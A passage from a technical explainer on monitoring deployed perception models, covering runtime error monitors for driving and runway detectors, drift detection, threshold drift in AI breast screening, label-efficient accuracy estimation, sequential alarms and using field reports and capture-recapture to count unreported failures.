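Cheng and colleagues tested the method on German traffic signs. They built a monitor for the stop sign only, and it tracked a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. With exact matching, it raised alarms on 32.92% of images, and the network had misclassified 10.13% of those. With γ = 3, it raised alarms on 4.58% of images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those.

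These results were encouraging, but the sample was probably tiny. All four percentages are consistent with 240 images, with 79 alarms (eight of them real) under exact matching and 11 alarms (six real) at γ = 3. If so, the looser matching removed 66 false alarms and lost two real ones. The 95% confidence interval for the share of alarms that were real at γ = 3 is about 23% to 83%. The results may also be somewhat optimistic because they come from validation images, which the method uses to choose γ.

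Later monitors store ranges instead of on/off patterns. Developers group the feature vectors of correct outputs into clusters and record the smallest and largest value of each feature in each cluster. These ranges form a box around each cluster, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new vector falls outside every box. Misclassified training images are often outliers that stretch the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues excluded these images, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision (the share of alarms that were real) stayed at 68%.

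A more recent approach tries to make the internal values understandable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) broke a network's internal values into 512 learned components, some of which respond to recognisable things such as runway markings. They could tell whether a runway was in view, with an AUROC of 0.96, by checking which of just 34 components were active.

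The test was artificial, however, because the images without a runway were crops that left out the runway's corners. A missing runway is easier to detect than a slight error in its estimated position, yet according to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. The main benefit so far is that a safety reviewer can inspect what the monitor responds to. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, includes a model's internal representation among its monitoring targets, along with the model's inputs and outputs.

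All monitors that store a model's internal values depend on its weights, so developers have to rebuild them when they update the model.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

Other monitors check whether the outputs make sense together. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes several that look for objects that flicker in and out of view or change class between images. Another check learns the usual size of bounding boxes in each part of the image, so it can flag a pedestrian who appears as tall as a house.

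A second sensor can reveal objects that the detector missed. For example, software can project lidar points onto the camera image, and a cluster of points standing on the road where the detector has drawn no box suggests a missed object. Another method runs the detector on images from two cameras with nearly the same view and looks for objects that it found in only one image.

These checks are good at finding geometric errors. They help less with classification, because a few lidar points can show that something is there without showing whether it is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two cameras can also fail together in fog or glare.

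Some inconsistencies are harmless. Salvi and colleagues describe a system approaching a stopped car. The system's tracker drops the car only after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten images a second, those 14 misses take 1.4 seconds, so a monitor for this hazard does not need to react to every missed detection.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested an ODD, an OOD and an OMS monitor together on the runway detector. About a third of the original training images were outside the ODD, so they removed those images and trained and validated the detector on the rest, which showed 27 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Each image passed through the ODD rules, the OOD monitor's brightness-type rules, the detector, and then an OMS monitor that used boxes around internal values.

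An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. To count as correct, a box had to overlap the true one by at least 70%, measured as the shared area divided by the total area that the two boxes cover. The study reports three measures, each as a share of all test images:

- **Safety gain:** errors that the monitors rejected.
- **Residual hazard:** errors that they accepted.
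- **Availability cost:** correct outputs that they rejected.

The last column below follows from the others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

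Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because together they caught far more errors than any one did alone. Residual hazard fell by about half, but the monitors rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have lowered the hazard to 12.0%. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the detector was still wrong on 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

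On this test set, the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at picking out errors, while the OMS monitor was nearly twice as good as chance. This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system out of conditions it was not designed for, even if the detector works there. Still, Dario and colleagues say that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical systems.

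### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues asked how much safety even a perfect OOD detector would provide. They mixed ordinary test images with images from 27 OOD datasets and simulated a detector that rejected exactly the OOD ones. The OOD images showed new classes, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool the model. They used two networks per OOD dataset, for a total of 54 scenarios.

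When the OOD images showed new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the networks' errors, because the networks also misclassified some ordinary images. It missed a larger share with the other kinds of OOD image. It also rejected many correct outputs. One network still classified 80% of images correctly after their brightness was doubled, but a perfect detector would reject all the brightened images.

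The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether they were scored on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection or error detection. A high OOD score can therefore give a false impression of safety, and Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch.

OOD detection may still be worth keeping because a monitor built from a model's past behaviour may fail on inputs unlike any earlier ones. Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, found evidence for this when they added noise, blur, fog and brightness changes to the runway images. With the mildest noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of images. The OOD monitor rejected all of these errors, while the OMS monitor caught about one in eight. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the OMS monitor caught only about one in seventeen errors.

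The OOD monitor achieved this rather crudely, by rejecting 99.8% of the mildly noisy images, even though the detector had handled two-thirds of the set correctly. It could also miss damage that left the measured properties mostly normal. With a medium level of one type of blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the OOD monitor caught less than a sixth of these errors.

A monitor trained directly on errors can fail even on familiar data. Salvi and colleagues trained several monitors on a driving detector's mistakes, and two of them improved safety no more than random alarms did. The study also separately examined misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car ahead, which occurred in about 0.5% of images. A neural-network monitor caught most of these misses but rejected 77% of the harmless images, while the readable rules rejected only 3% of the harmless images but caught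 none of the dangerous misses. Because only about a dozen test images contained such misses, these results are weak evidence about which monitor is best, but they show how hard it is to find rare errors.

Both arguments can be right. Guérin and colleagues are arguing about how to score a monitor, and they recommend including OOD images in tests of error detection. An OOD monitor is then credited for the errors it catches on unfamiliar inputs and penalized for needless rejections.

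### Rare errors and the choice of threshold

Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of 10,000 images, and a monitor catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct outputs. The monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms point to actual errors.

In general, if the model's error rate is e, the monitor catches a share r of errors, and it wrongly flags a share a of correct outputs, then:

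share of alarms that are real = e·r / (e·r + (1 − e)·a)

If the model were wrong on 20% of images, 82% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. So improving the model makes each alarm less likely to be real, unless the monitor improves too. With a model error rate of 1%, half of the alarms would be real only if the monitor wrongly flagged just 0.9% of correct outputs.

At ten images a second, 585 alarms in 10,000 images would be about 35 a minute. One remedy is to act only after three consecutive alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would start at only one image in 8,000. But consecutive images show almost the same scene, so low sun that causes a false alarm in one will probably cause another in the next.

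Most monitors output a score, and developers choose the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. In a simulated driving task, Kapoor and colleagues chose a more cautious threshold for recognising when the car had reached a target, which raised recall from 83% to 93% but lowered precision from 87% to 79%.

Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs, which gives the 5% false-alarm rate above. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared this convention with other ways of choosing thresholds, using 24 monitors and nine threats, such as new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when developers had examples of the threat that the monitor would later face, but monitors are supposed to protect against threats that developers did not expect. Adding a mixture of other threats to the ordinary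 data was no substitute, and ordinary data alone worked as well as the mixture or better when the tuning method suited it.

The metric that developers optimise also matters. A common choice is F1, which combines precision and recall. In 116 of 864 experiments, tuning for F1 produced a threshold that rejected every input. This can happen when errors are common in the tuning data. If 60% of the examples are errors, rejecting everything gives 100% recall, 60% precision and a fairly high F1 of 75%.

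For unknown threats, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning the monitor on ordinary data with the g-mean, √(recall × specificity), where specificity is the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything scores zero. But the g-mean doesn't account for how rare errors are, so the monitor with 585 alarms scores 92% even though 85% of its alarms are false.

A threshold for a real vehicle therefore has to weigh the harm from unhandled errors against the harm from needless fallbacks. The example monitor raises 5.5 false alarms for every error it catches. If the fallback always prevents the harm from an error, the monitor is worth using only if an unhandled error does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless fallback. Easing off the accelerator would often meet that condition, but an emergency stop in fast traffic might not.

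### What the fallback costs

Ferreira and colleagues point out that most research on these monitors does not address what the system should do after an alarm. The most common response in their survey is to switch to a simpler controller that does not rely on the suspect component. That is difficult when the component is the camera system, because the simpler controller still needs the positions of the road and the other vehicles.

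The usual alternatives are to hand control to a person or to brake. A handover is dangerous when there are only seconds to react, and in the Tempe crash the operator was looking down. Frequent false alarms would also cause frequent requests to take over. Braking can be dangerous on a motorway, where following traffic may not expect it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so the public does not know whether a monitor triggered either one. The crashes show that a stationary car is not necessarily safe, and an aircraft on approach cannot stop at all.

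Milder fallbacks do less harm when the alarm is false. Ferreira and colleagues describe switching to a backup sensor, examining an uncertain part of the scene at higher resolution, and removing a known type of noise from the image. They also suggest that if a system can't reliably classify an object as a car or a truck, it could report just "vehicle", which may be enough for the planner to avoid it. Developers can use a sensitive threshold for these responses and reserve hard braking for stronger evidence, such as conflicting camera and lidar results over several images about whether the lane ahead is clear.

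## Tracking a deployed model's error rate with few labels

Engineers tracking performance can wait days or weeks for labels, but they still get only a few. They can compare inputs and outputs with very little effort, then use a few hundred labels on the questions those comparisons leave open.

### Comparing live inputs with a reference sample

A drift test checks whether live inputs differ from a reference sample, such as the test set, by more than chance would explain. Engineers first reduce each image to a number, for example its brightness. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, then finds the brightness level at which the two samples differ most in the share of images below it. Suppose 30% of the reference images and 37% of the live images fall below that level. With 1,000 images in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above 6.1 points only about 5% of the time, so this 7-point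 gap would raise an alarm.

The alarm shows that the streets have become darker, but the detector may still work well on darker streets. Harmless alarms become more common as the samples grow, because the threshold shrinks. With 100,000 images in each sample, a gap of 0.6 points triggers the alarm, and two ordinary weeks of driving could easily differ by that much.

A harmful shift can also be too small to detect. Suppose 1% of live images show riders on a new kind of scooter, and the detector misses all of them. If it was wrong on 1% of images before, its error rate has roughly doubled. But replacing 1% of the images changes the share of images below any brightness level by at most one percentage point, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs about 37,000 images in each sample for a gap that size to cross the threshold. A measurement designed to pick out scooters would do much better, but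 designing one requires knowing to look for them.

### A software upgrade in breast screening

Engineers can run the same comparison on a model's outputs, which change only when the model responds to whatever has changed in the inputs. A good example comes from breast screening in the Grampian region of Scotland. Researchers there ran Mia, a commercial AI system, on 55,916 past screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and a score at or above a threshold means that the woman should come back for more tests. (Radiologists call the share of women called back the "recall rate", which is unrelated to a detector's recall.)

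At the preset threshold, Mia would have called back 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had called back 5.0%. The vendor used labelled local examinations to set a higher threshold. The researchers then noticed that Mia's monthly call-back rate had jumped on four of the five X-ray machines, on different dates, from between 8.3% and 13.2% to between 23.8% and 38.6%. Mia had not changed, but the researchers found from the image files that each jump coincided with a software upgrade on the X-ray machine.

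The jump was visible without labels, but judging whether it was harmful took more information. The first human reader's call-back rate had barely moved, and screening found cancer in only 0.8% of the examinations, so nearly all the extra call-backs had to be false alarms. The repair also needed labels, because the vendor set separate thresholds for the old and new software and had to add 35 cancer cases to the post-upgrade data, which contained very few. With both thresholds, Mia would have called back 13.0% of women and caught 91.4% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 5.4% and 86.1% for the first reader.

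*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in live use. Google's mammography system ran in shadow mode at 12 London sites, reading live images without affecting anyone's care. Its thresholds had been set using data from 2016, and the trial took place in 2023. After about two weeks, the system's call-back rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. New thresholds lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The system ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as it had in earlier tests, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both, so the main problem was the choice of threshold.

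A fall in the share of cancers detected would have been much harder to notice. The trial included 73 cancers found at screening in roughly six weeks, or about 12 a week. A system that catches 90% of them misses about one a week, and chance variation could hide a rise to two for many weeks. Some missed cancers are also found only at the next screening, three years later. Kelly and colleagues report that the women attending varied so much from week to week that drift was difficult to detect.

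### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If a calibrated model's average confidence is 92% over a million unlabelled images, it should classify about 920,000 of them correctly. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so engineers first correct the confidence using labelled validation data. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A larger T lowers the confidence. Engineers choose the T that makes average confidence equal accuracy on the validation set, then use the same T on live inputs.

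A single T can leave errors in confidence that cancel out on the validation set. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the objects it calls cars and 70% of those it calls cyclists, and it outputs "car" nine times as often. After temperature scaling, its average confidence might be 96% for cars and 61% for cyclists. Overall confidence and overall accuracy are both 92.5%, so the correction looks perfect. In a city where the model outputs "car" and "cyclist" equally often, the estimated accuracy would be 78.5% and the true accuracy 82.5%.

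MOVAL, a tool that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, avoids this by fitting a separate correction for each class j that the model outputs:

T_j = the T that minimises |average confidence − accuracy| over validation images that the model assigns to class j

MOVAL can also estimate measures such as recall, which depend on the objects the model assigned to the wrong class. If the model is 90% confident that an object is a car, MOVAL divides the other 10% evenly among the remaining classes, including cyclist. Adding up the cyclist shares for all objects the model labelled as something else gives the expected number of missed cyclists. The even split is crude, since a model is more likely to confuse a cyclist with a pedestrian than with a lorry.

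Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks and 6,572 test settings, including artificially degraded photographs and scans from unfamiliar hospitals. The strongest version averages the results of three calibrated methods. On classification tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. It also improved estimates of recall, which were off by 15.8 points, and precision, which were off by 24.1. For outlining organs in two-dimensional heart scans, the average error in the estimated F1 score fell from 7.1 points to 3.4.

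These errors are large compared with many changes that matter. When the taxi fleet began to encounter half its pedestrians at night, its recall fell by 3.6 points. An estimate that is often wrong by more than that could easily miss the drop. MOVAL is better suited to detecting a collapse, such as a model that fails on most images from a new scanner.

It also depends on the type of shift. Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner or protocol. They advise users to check that the labelling rules and patient population have stayed the same, and say that MOVAL works best when class frequencies are also similar. When the link between confidence and correctness may have changed, they recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

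Other label-free methods learn from past examples how far accuracy falls as inputs move away from the training data. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Evaluate* that developers must retrain most of these estimators for each new model. Even a simple confidence threshold needs resetting, so every model update creates monitoring work.

### Correcting automatic guesses with a few labels

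With a small random sample of labels, engineers no longer have to assume that automatic guesses are accurate. Suppose a second model, too large to run in a car, processes 50,000 recorded images overnight. Wherever it disagrees with the detector, engineers count a predicted error. People then label 500 of the images, drawn at random. The prediction-powered estimate combines the two sources:

error rate ≈ mean predicted error on all inputs + mean of (true error − predicted error) on the labelled inputs

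Say the predicted error rate is 2.0% overall. On the 500 labelled images, the detector was wrong on 15 (3.0%), while the large model predicted 11 errors (2.2%). The predictions were 0.8 points too low on the labelled images, so the corrected estimate is 2.0% + (3.0% − 2.2%) = 2.8%.

The second term corrects systematic bias in the predictions. If the large model overlooks the same pedestrians as the detector, it predicts too few errors on labelled and unlabelled images alike, and the labelled images show by how much. This works only if the labelled images are a random sample or engineers know how likely each image was to be selected, so engineers can't use mistakes that drivers report as the labelled sample.

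The predictions can make the estimate more precise. With the 500 labels alone, the estimate would be 3.0% with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 0.76 points. If ten of the 11 predicted errors were real, the standard error of the prediction-powered estimate would be 0.49 points. Reaching that precision without predictions would take about 1,200 labels. Hoeffding's bound would give much wider margins in both cases, because it holds for any error rate and is loose when errors are rare.

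Poor predictions make the estimate worse. If none of the 11 predicted errors were real, the standard error would rise to 1.0 points, and the engineers would have done better to ignore the large model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore multiply the predicted errors in both terms by a weight η. At η = 1 the result is the estimate above, and at η = 0 it uses only the labels. The best weight is

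η = Cov(true error, predicted error) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(predicted error)]

where n is the number of labelled inputs and N the number of unlabelled ones. The covariance in the numerator is close to zero when the predictions have little to do with the real errors. Zhang and colleagues estimate η from recent data, and the overall estimate stays unbiased as long as η does not depend on the batch that they are currently evaluating.

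### Choosing which inputs to label

When errors are rare, most labels in a random sample only confirm that the model was right. Importance sampling selects suspicious inputs more often and weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 10,000 images, and 80 of those errors are among the 1,000 images with the lowest confidence. Engineers label 250 random images from this group and 250 from the other 9,000. Each error they find in the low-confidence group then counts as 4, and each error in the other group counts as 36. On average they find 20 errors in the first group and about 0.56 in the second, which gives the correct total of 20 × 4 + 0.56 × 36 = 100. The standard error of the estimated error rate is 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for 500 labels chosen at random from all the images. Random sampling would need nearly twice as many labels to match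 this precision.

The danger is a confident mistake. It is unlikely to be in the sample, and if it is, it counts for 36 images and can distort the estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, try to steady the result by first dividing the inputs into groups, or strata, such as day and night. Each stratum gets a share of the labels equal to its share of the inputs, and importance sampling chooses the images within it. With w_j as the share of inputs in stratum j, the estimate is

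error rate ≈ Σ_j w_j × (weighted error rate in stratum j)

They compared sampling methods on six datasets. The last two columns below show how many randomly sampled labels each label was worth, so 9 means that 100 labels were as informative as 900 randomly sampled ones.

| Dataset | Model's error rate | Labels | Importance sampling | Importance sampling within strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
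| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast tumours | 2.46% | 50 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits (Digits) | 3.78% | 80 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Credit defaults | 18.88% | 500 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The largest gains came where errors were rarest, which is encouraging for safety-critical systems. On the breast tumour data, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better. Strata did not always help. On Digits, plain importance sampling did better, and on MNIST a method that adjusts its choices as labels arrive did better still, at 10.3. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also tried several settings for how strongly to favour suspicious inputs, whereas an engineer has to pick one before seeing the labels.

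### Alarms under continuous checking

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if it is run once. If engineers test a fresh sample every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If they instead add each week's labels to one growing sample, false alarms accumulate more slowly but don't stop, because every new check can cross the threshold by chance.

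A sequential test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often engineers check. A simple version splits a 5% false-alarm probability among the checks, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that. The total never exceeds 5%, but later checks soon become so strict that they detect almost nothing. Better methods compute a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since deployment that, with high probability, stays below the true average at every time t. This bound needs a wider margin than a single test does, so the alarm comes later.

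Zhang and colleagues combine such a bound with the prediction-powered estimate. Their monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε

where U₀ is an upper bound on the error rate under normal conditions and ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. If U₀ is 2.4% and ε is one point, the alarm comes once L_t exceeds 3.4%.

In one test, the prediction-powered monitor tracked an image classifier while noise was gradually added to the classifier's inputs. At each step the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labels did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a second test, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error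 rate crossed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530.

The unlabelled inputs therefore shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. These gains were modest, and both delays were still long even though Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%. A stricter limit would have delayed the alarms further. Worse automatic guesses also delayed the alarm on the language model, which came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest.

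Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. Suppose a model's error rate is 2% for 200 days and then jumps to 5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average takes another 100 days to reach 3%, even if engineers measure every error perfectly. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting deterioration. Other sequential methods test the current error rate, which works better for detecting a sudden failure.

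### Failures that an average hides

A rare situation barely affects an average, however badly the model performs in it. *CUBICS*, a method from Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divides the ODD into situations, such as each combination of weather and time of day, and keeps a separate estimate for each. The estimate is Bayesian, which means that it starts from an assumption and changes as evidence arrives. If every recall from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first, then after some detections and misses:

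expected recall = (found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

With no data, this gives a recall estimate of 50%. After one missed truck on a foggy night, the only such case in the data, the estimate is 33%, whereas the raw recall would be 0%. When the system is unsure of the situation, it divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if fog has a probability of 80% and clear weather 20%, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 in clear weather.

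Herd and colleagues applied the method to a YOLOv12 object detector and 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The results for people were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

Only 22 of the 24,650 people in the data appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. If the detector had missed all 22, overall recall would have fallen by just 0.02 points, too little for an engineer tracking only that figure to notice.

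A sample of 22 people is small, but it still supports a rough estimate. Under the same starting assumption, the true recall in this situation has a 95% probability of lying between about 10% and 44%, well below the overall figure. However, that calculation treats the 22 people as independent, and several may have appeared in the same image. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Expected recall is 21.7% under a pessimistic assumption and 28.3% under an optimistic one, while the clear daytime figure hardly changes. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data there.

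Finer divisions reveal more local failures but leave less evidence for each situation. Ten conditions with three values each would create 59,049 situations, most of them with little or no data. Misclassified situations also distort the results, because a few easy daytime cases classified as fog can make a poor detector look better. The method also gives old evidence as much weight as new, so years of good results could hide a recent decline.

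### No failures in 300 encounters

A model can still have a nonzero error rate in situations where it has no recorded failures. Suppose a detector has encountered 300 people in wheelchairs and missed none. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is about 5%, so with 95% confidence the miss rate is at most about 1%. In general, after n independent encounters without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

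A model that detects 300 wheelchair users without a miss could therefore still miss one in a hundred. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 encounters without a miss, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. For rare situations, even 300 encounters can be hard to collect. The 10,000 driving images contained 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, so at that rate 300 would take about 136,000 images. Choosing foggy images to label reduces the labelling work, but the fleet still has to encounter 300 people in those conditions.

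When some failures have occurred, an exact binomial bound replaces the rule of three. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) give the example of a detector that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, it has to miss fewer than 149, even though 0.2% would be 200. They then suppose that 0.05% of the inputs in use come from outside the intended conditions, for instance because a car built for Germany has crossed into France. No test covers those inputs, so they assume the detector fails on all of them, which lowers the permitted miss rate within the intended conditions to about 0.15%.

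## How reports of mistakes become a changed model

Performance tracking can show that a detector is missing more pedestrians, but developers need individual cases to find out why and fix the detector. Many of these cases come from field reports, which are records of actual or apparent mistakes the system made in use. The reports can come from people or from automatic triggers.

### Where field reports come from

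Suppose a driver-assistance system heads for a cyclist it has not detected, and the driver takes the wheel. The recording shows that the driver intervened and how they steered, but not why. Somebody still has to label the undetected cyclist by drawing a box around them. In other recordings, the driver will have taken over for a harmless reason, such as wanting a different exit.

| Source | What a report contains | What the source misses |
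|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over | A sign that the driver objected, and an example of what to do instead | Mistakes the driver did not notice or put up with |
| Remote assistant answers a question from the car | A label for that one question | Confident mistakes, because the car sends no question |
| User rates or complains | Usually only that something went wrong, though a correction is a label | The experience of everyone who stays silent |
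| Outside observer, such as a journalist or bystander | An account of the event, often without sensor data | Minor events, and events nobody saw |
| Automatic trigger | A recording and the type of inconsistency | Mistakes that cause no inconsistency |

Remote assistants' answers are the closest thing to ready-made labels here. Developers still have to check the answers before training on them, because an assistant under time pressure can be wrong, as one was about a school bus. If a detector misses a pedestrian and nobody notices, the miss will be reported only if it sets off an automatic trigger.

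Counts of driver takeovers are hard to interpret. Fortune (2025) described crowd-sourced figures in which the highway miles Tesla's driver-assistance software drove per critical intervention rose from 85 to 724 in about half a year. Such figures depend on which interventions drivers log as critical, where they drive, and how much they trust the new version. The average is also imprecise when there are few interventions. If the 724 miles were an average over ten interventions, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 390 to 1,510 miles.

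Most users never report anything. SE-ML's *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, notes that users often ignore passive feedback forms. It recommends quick ratings, a way to submit a corrected output, and messages that tell people what their feedback changed. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that collecting reports from the public is worth the effort because they reveal new problems, and combining many of them helps developers decide what to do.

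Outside observers see a small and skewed selection of events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the mandatory reports reached 22. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match), and media reports came an average of 170 days after the event. The comparison is a little unfair to the database, which also includes incidents in other states and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Still, only two of the five abrupt changes in the mandatory record also appeared in the media record.

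Automatic triggers work without anyone having to notice a mistake. By 2021 Tesla had developed more than 200 of them, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021). Some fired when two cameras, or a camera and the radar, gave inconsistent detections. Others picked out situations that might need special care, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on top. Tesla also ran a new network in shadow mode and compared its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. A disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. The comparison can't detect a mistake they all make, such as overlooking the same pedestrian.

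Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, has described a trigger that compares the model's prediction with what happened next (Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*). This works particularly well for forecasts, because the recording contains the right answer a few seconds later. For example, if the model predicted that a parked van would stay where it was but the van pulled out, the recording shows the error without anyone having to label it.

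At Waymo, feedback from riders and local communities supplements the automated critic that searches the company's driving data. This feedback may be valuable because Waymo builds both the driving model and the critic from the same foundation model, a large general model that it adapts to each task. If that model has never learned to recognise some kind of object, the car could drive too close to one and the critic could rate the drive as good, but a frightened passenger would still complain.

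### Estimating the failures nobody reported

Two incomplete lists of failures can show roughly how many failures are missing from both. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count animals. Suppose internal monitoring finds 40 failures in a month, outsiders report 30, and 12 are on both lists. Internal monitoring therefore found 12 of the outsiders' 30 failures, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all failures, there were 100 in total:

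estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so about 42 remain unknown.

An overlap of only 12 makes the estimate uncertain. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of how completely doctors and laboratories report the disease, uses Chapman's version of the formula, which reduces bias in small samples. Here it gives (41 × 31) / 13 − 1, or about 97, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 to 129. Between 7 and 71 failures could therefore be missing from both lists.

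The calculation also assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more likely to be on the other, but this is often false. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the same people who notify the disease registers. Such a link inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose engineers found six of the 12 shared failures only because customers had complained about them. On its own, internal monitoring would have found 34 failures, six of them also on the outsiders' list, and the estimate would have been 34 × 30 / 6 = 170.

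Two sources can also detect the same cases without any contact between them. When a car brakes hard, both its passengers and its monitors are likely to detect it, while both may miss a near miss without hard braking. If there were 100 more failures that neither source could detect, all three counts would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 200.

Some errors make the estimate too high, so it can't be treated as a minimum. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists reliable matching among the method's assumptions. If engineers miss three of the 12 matches between the lists, the estimate rises to 133. The method also assumes a fixed population of cases, so both lists have to cover the same fleet and month.

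The French review recommends using at least three sources, because engineers can't tell from two lists alone whether the lists are independent. With a third source, such as shadow mode, engineers can look only at the failures it found and check whether those on the internal list are unusually likely to also be on the outsiders' list. This check doesn't help with failures that all three sources miss.

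### Situations that produce too many reports

Reports can also show where failures are concentrated, provided that engineers know how much people use the system in each situation. Otherwise they may mistake growth for danger. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the media stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. (The fall was small enough to be due to chance.)

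Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turn this comparison into a sequential test, so engineers can check the result after every report without accumulating false alarms. They developed it for groups of people, but it works equally well for driving conditions. Let μ₀ be a situation's share of all use and μ its share of reports. The test looks for evidence that

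μ > β · μ₀

where β is a factor that the operator chooses. Suppose 4% of a fleet's trips take place in fog and β is 1.75. The test then raises an alarm once there is enough evidence that fog accounts for more than 7% of reports.

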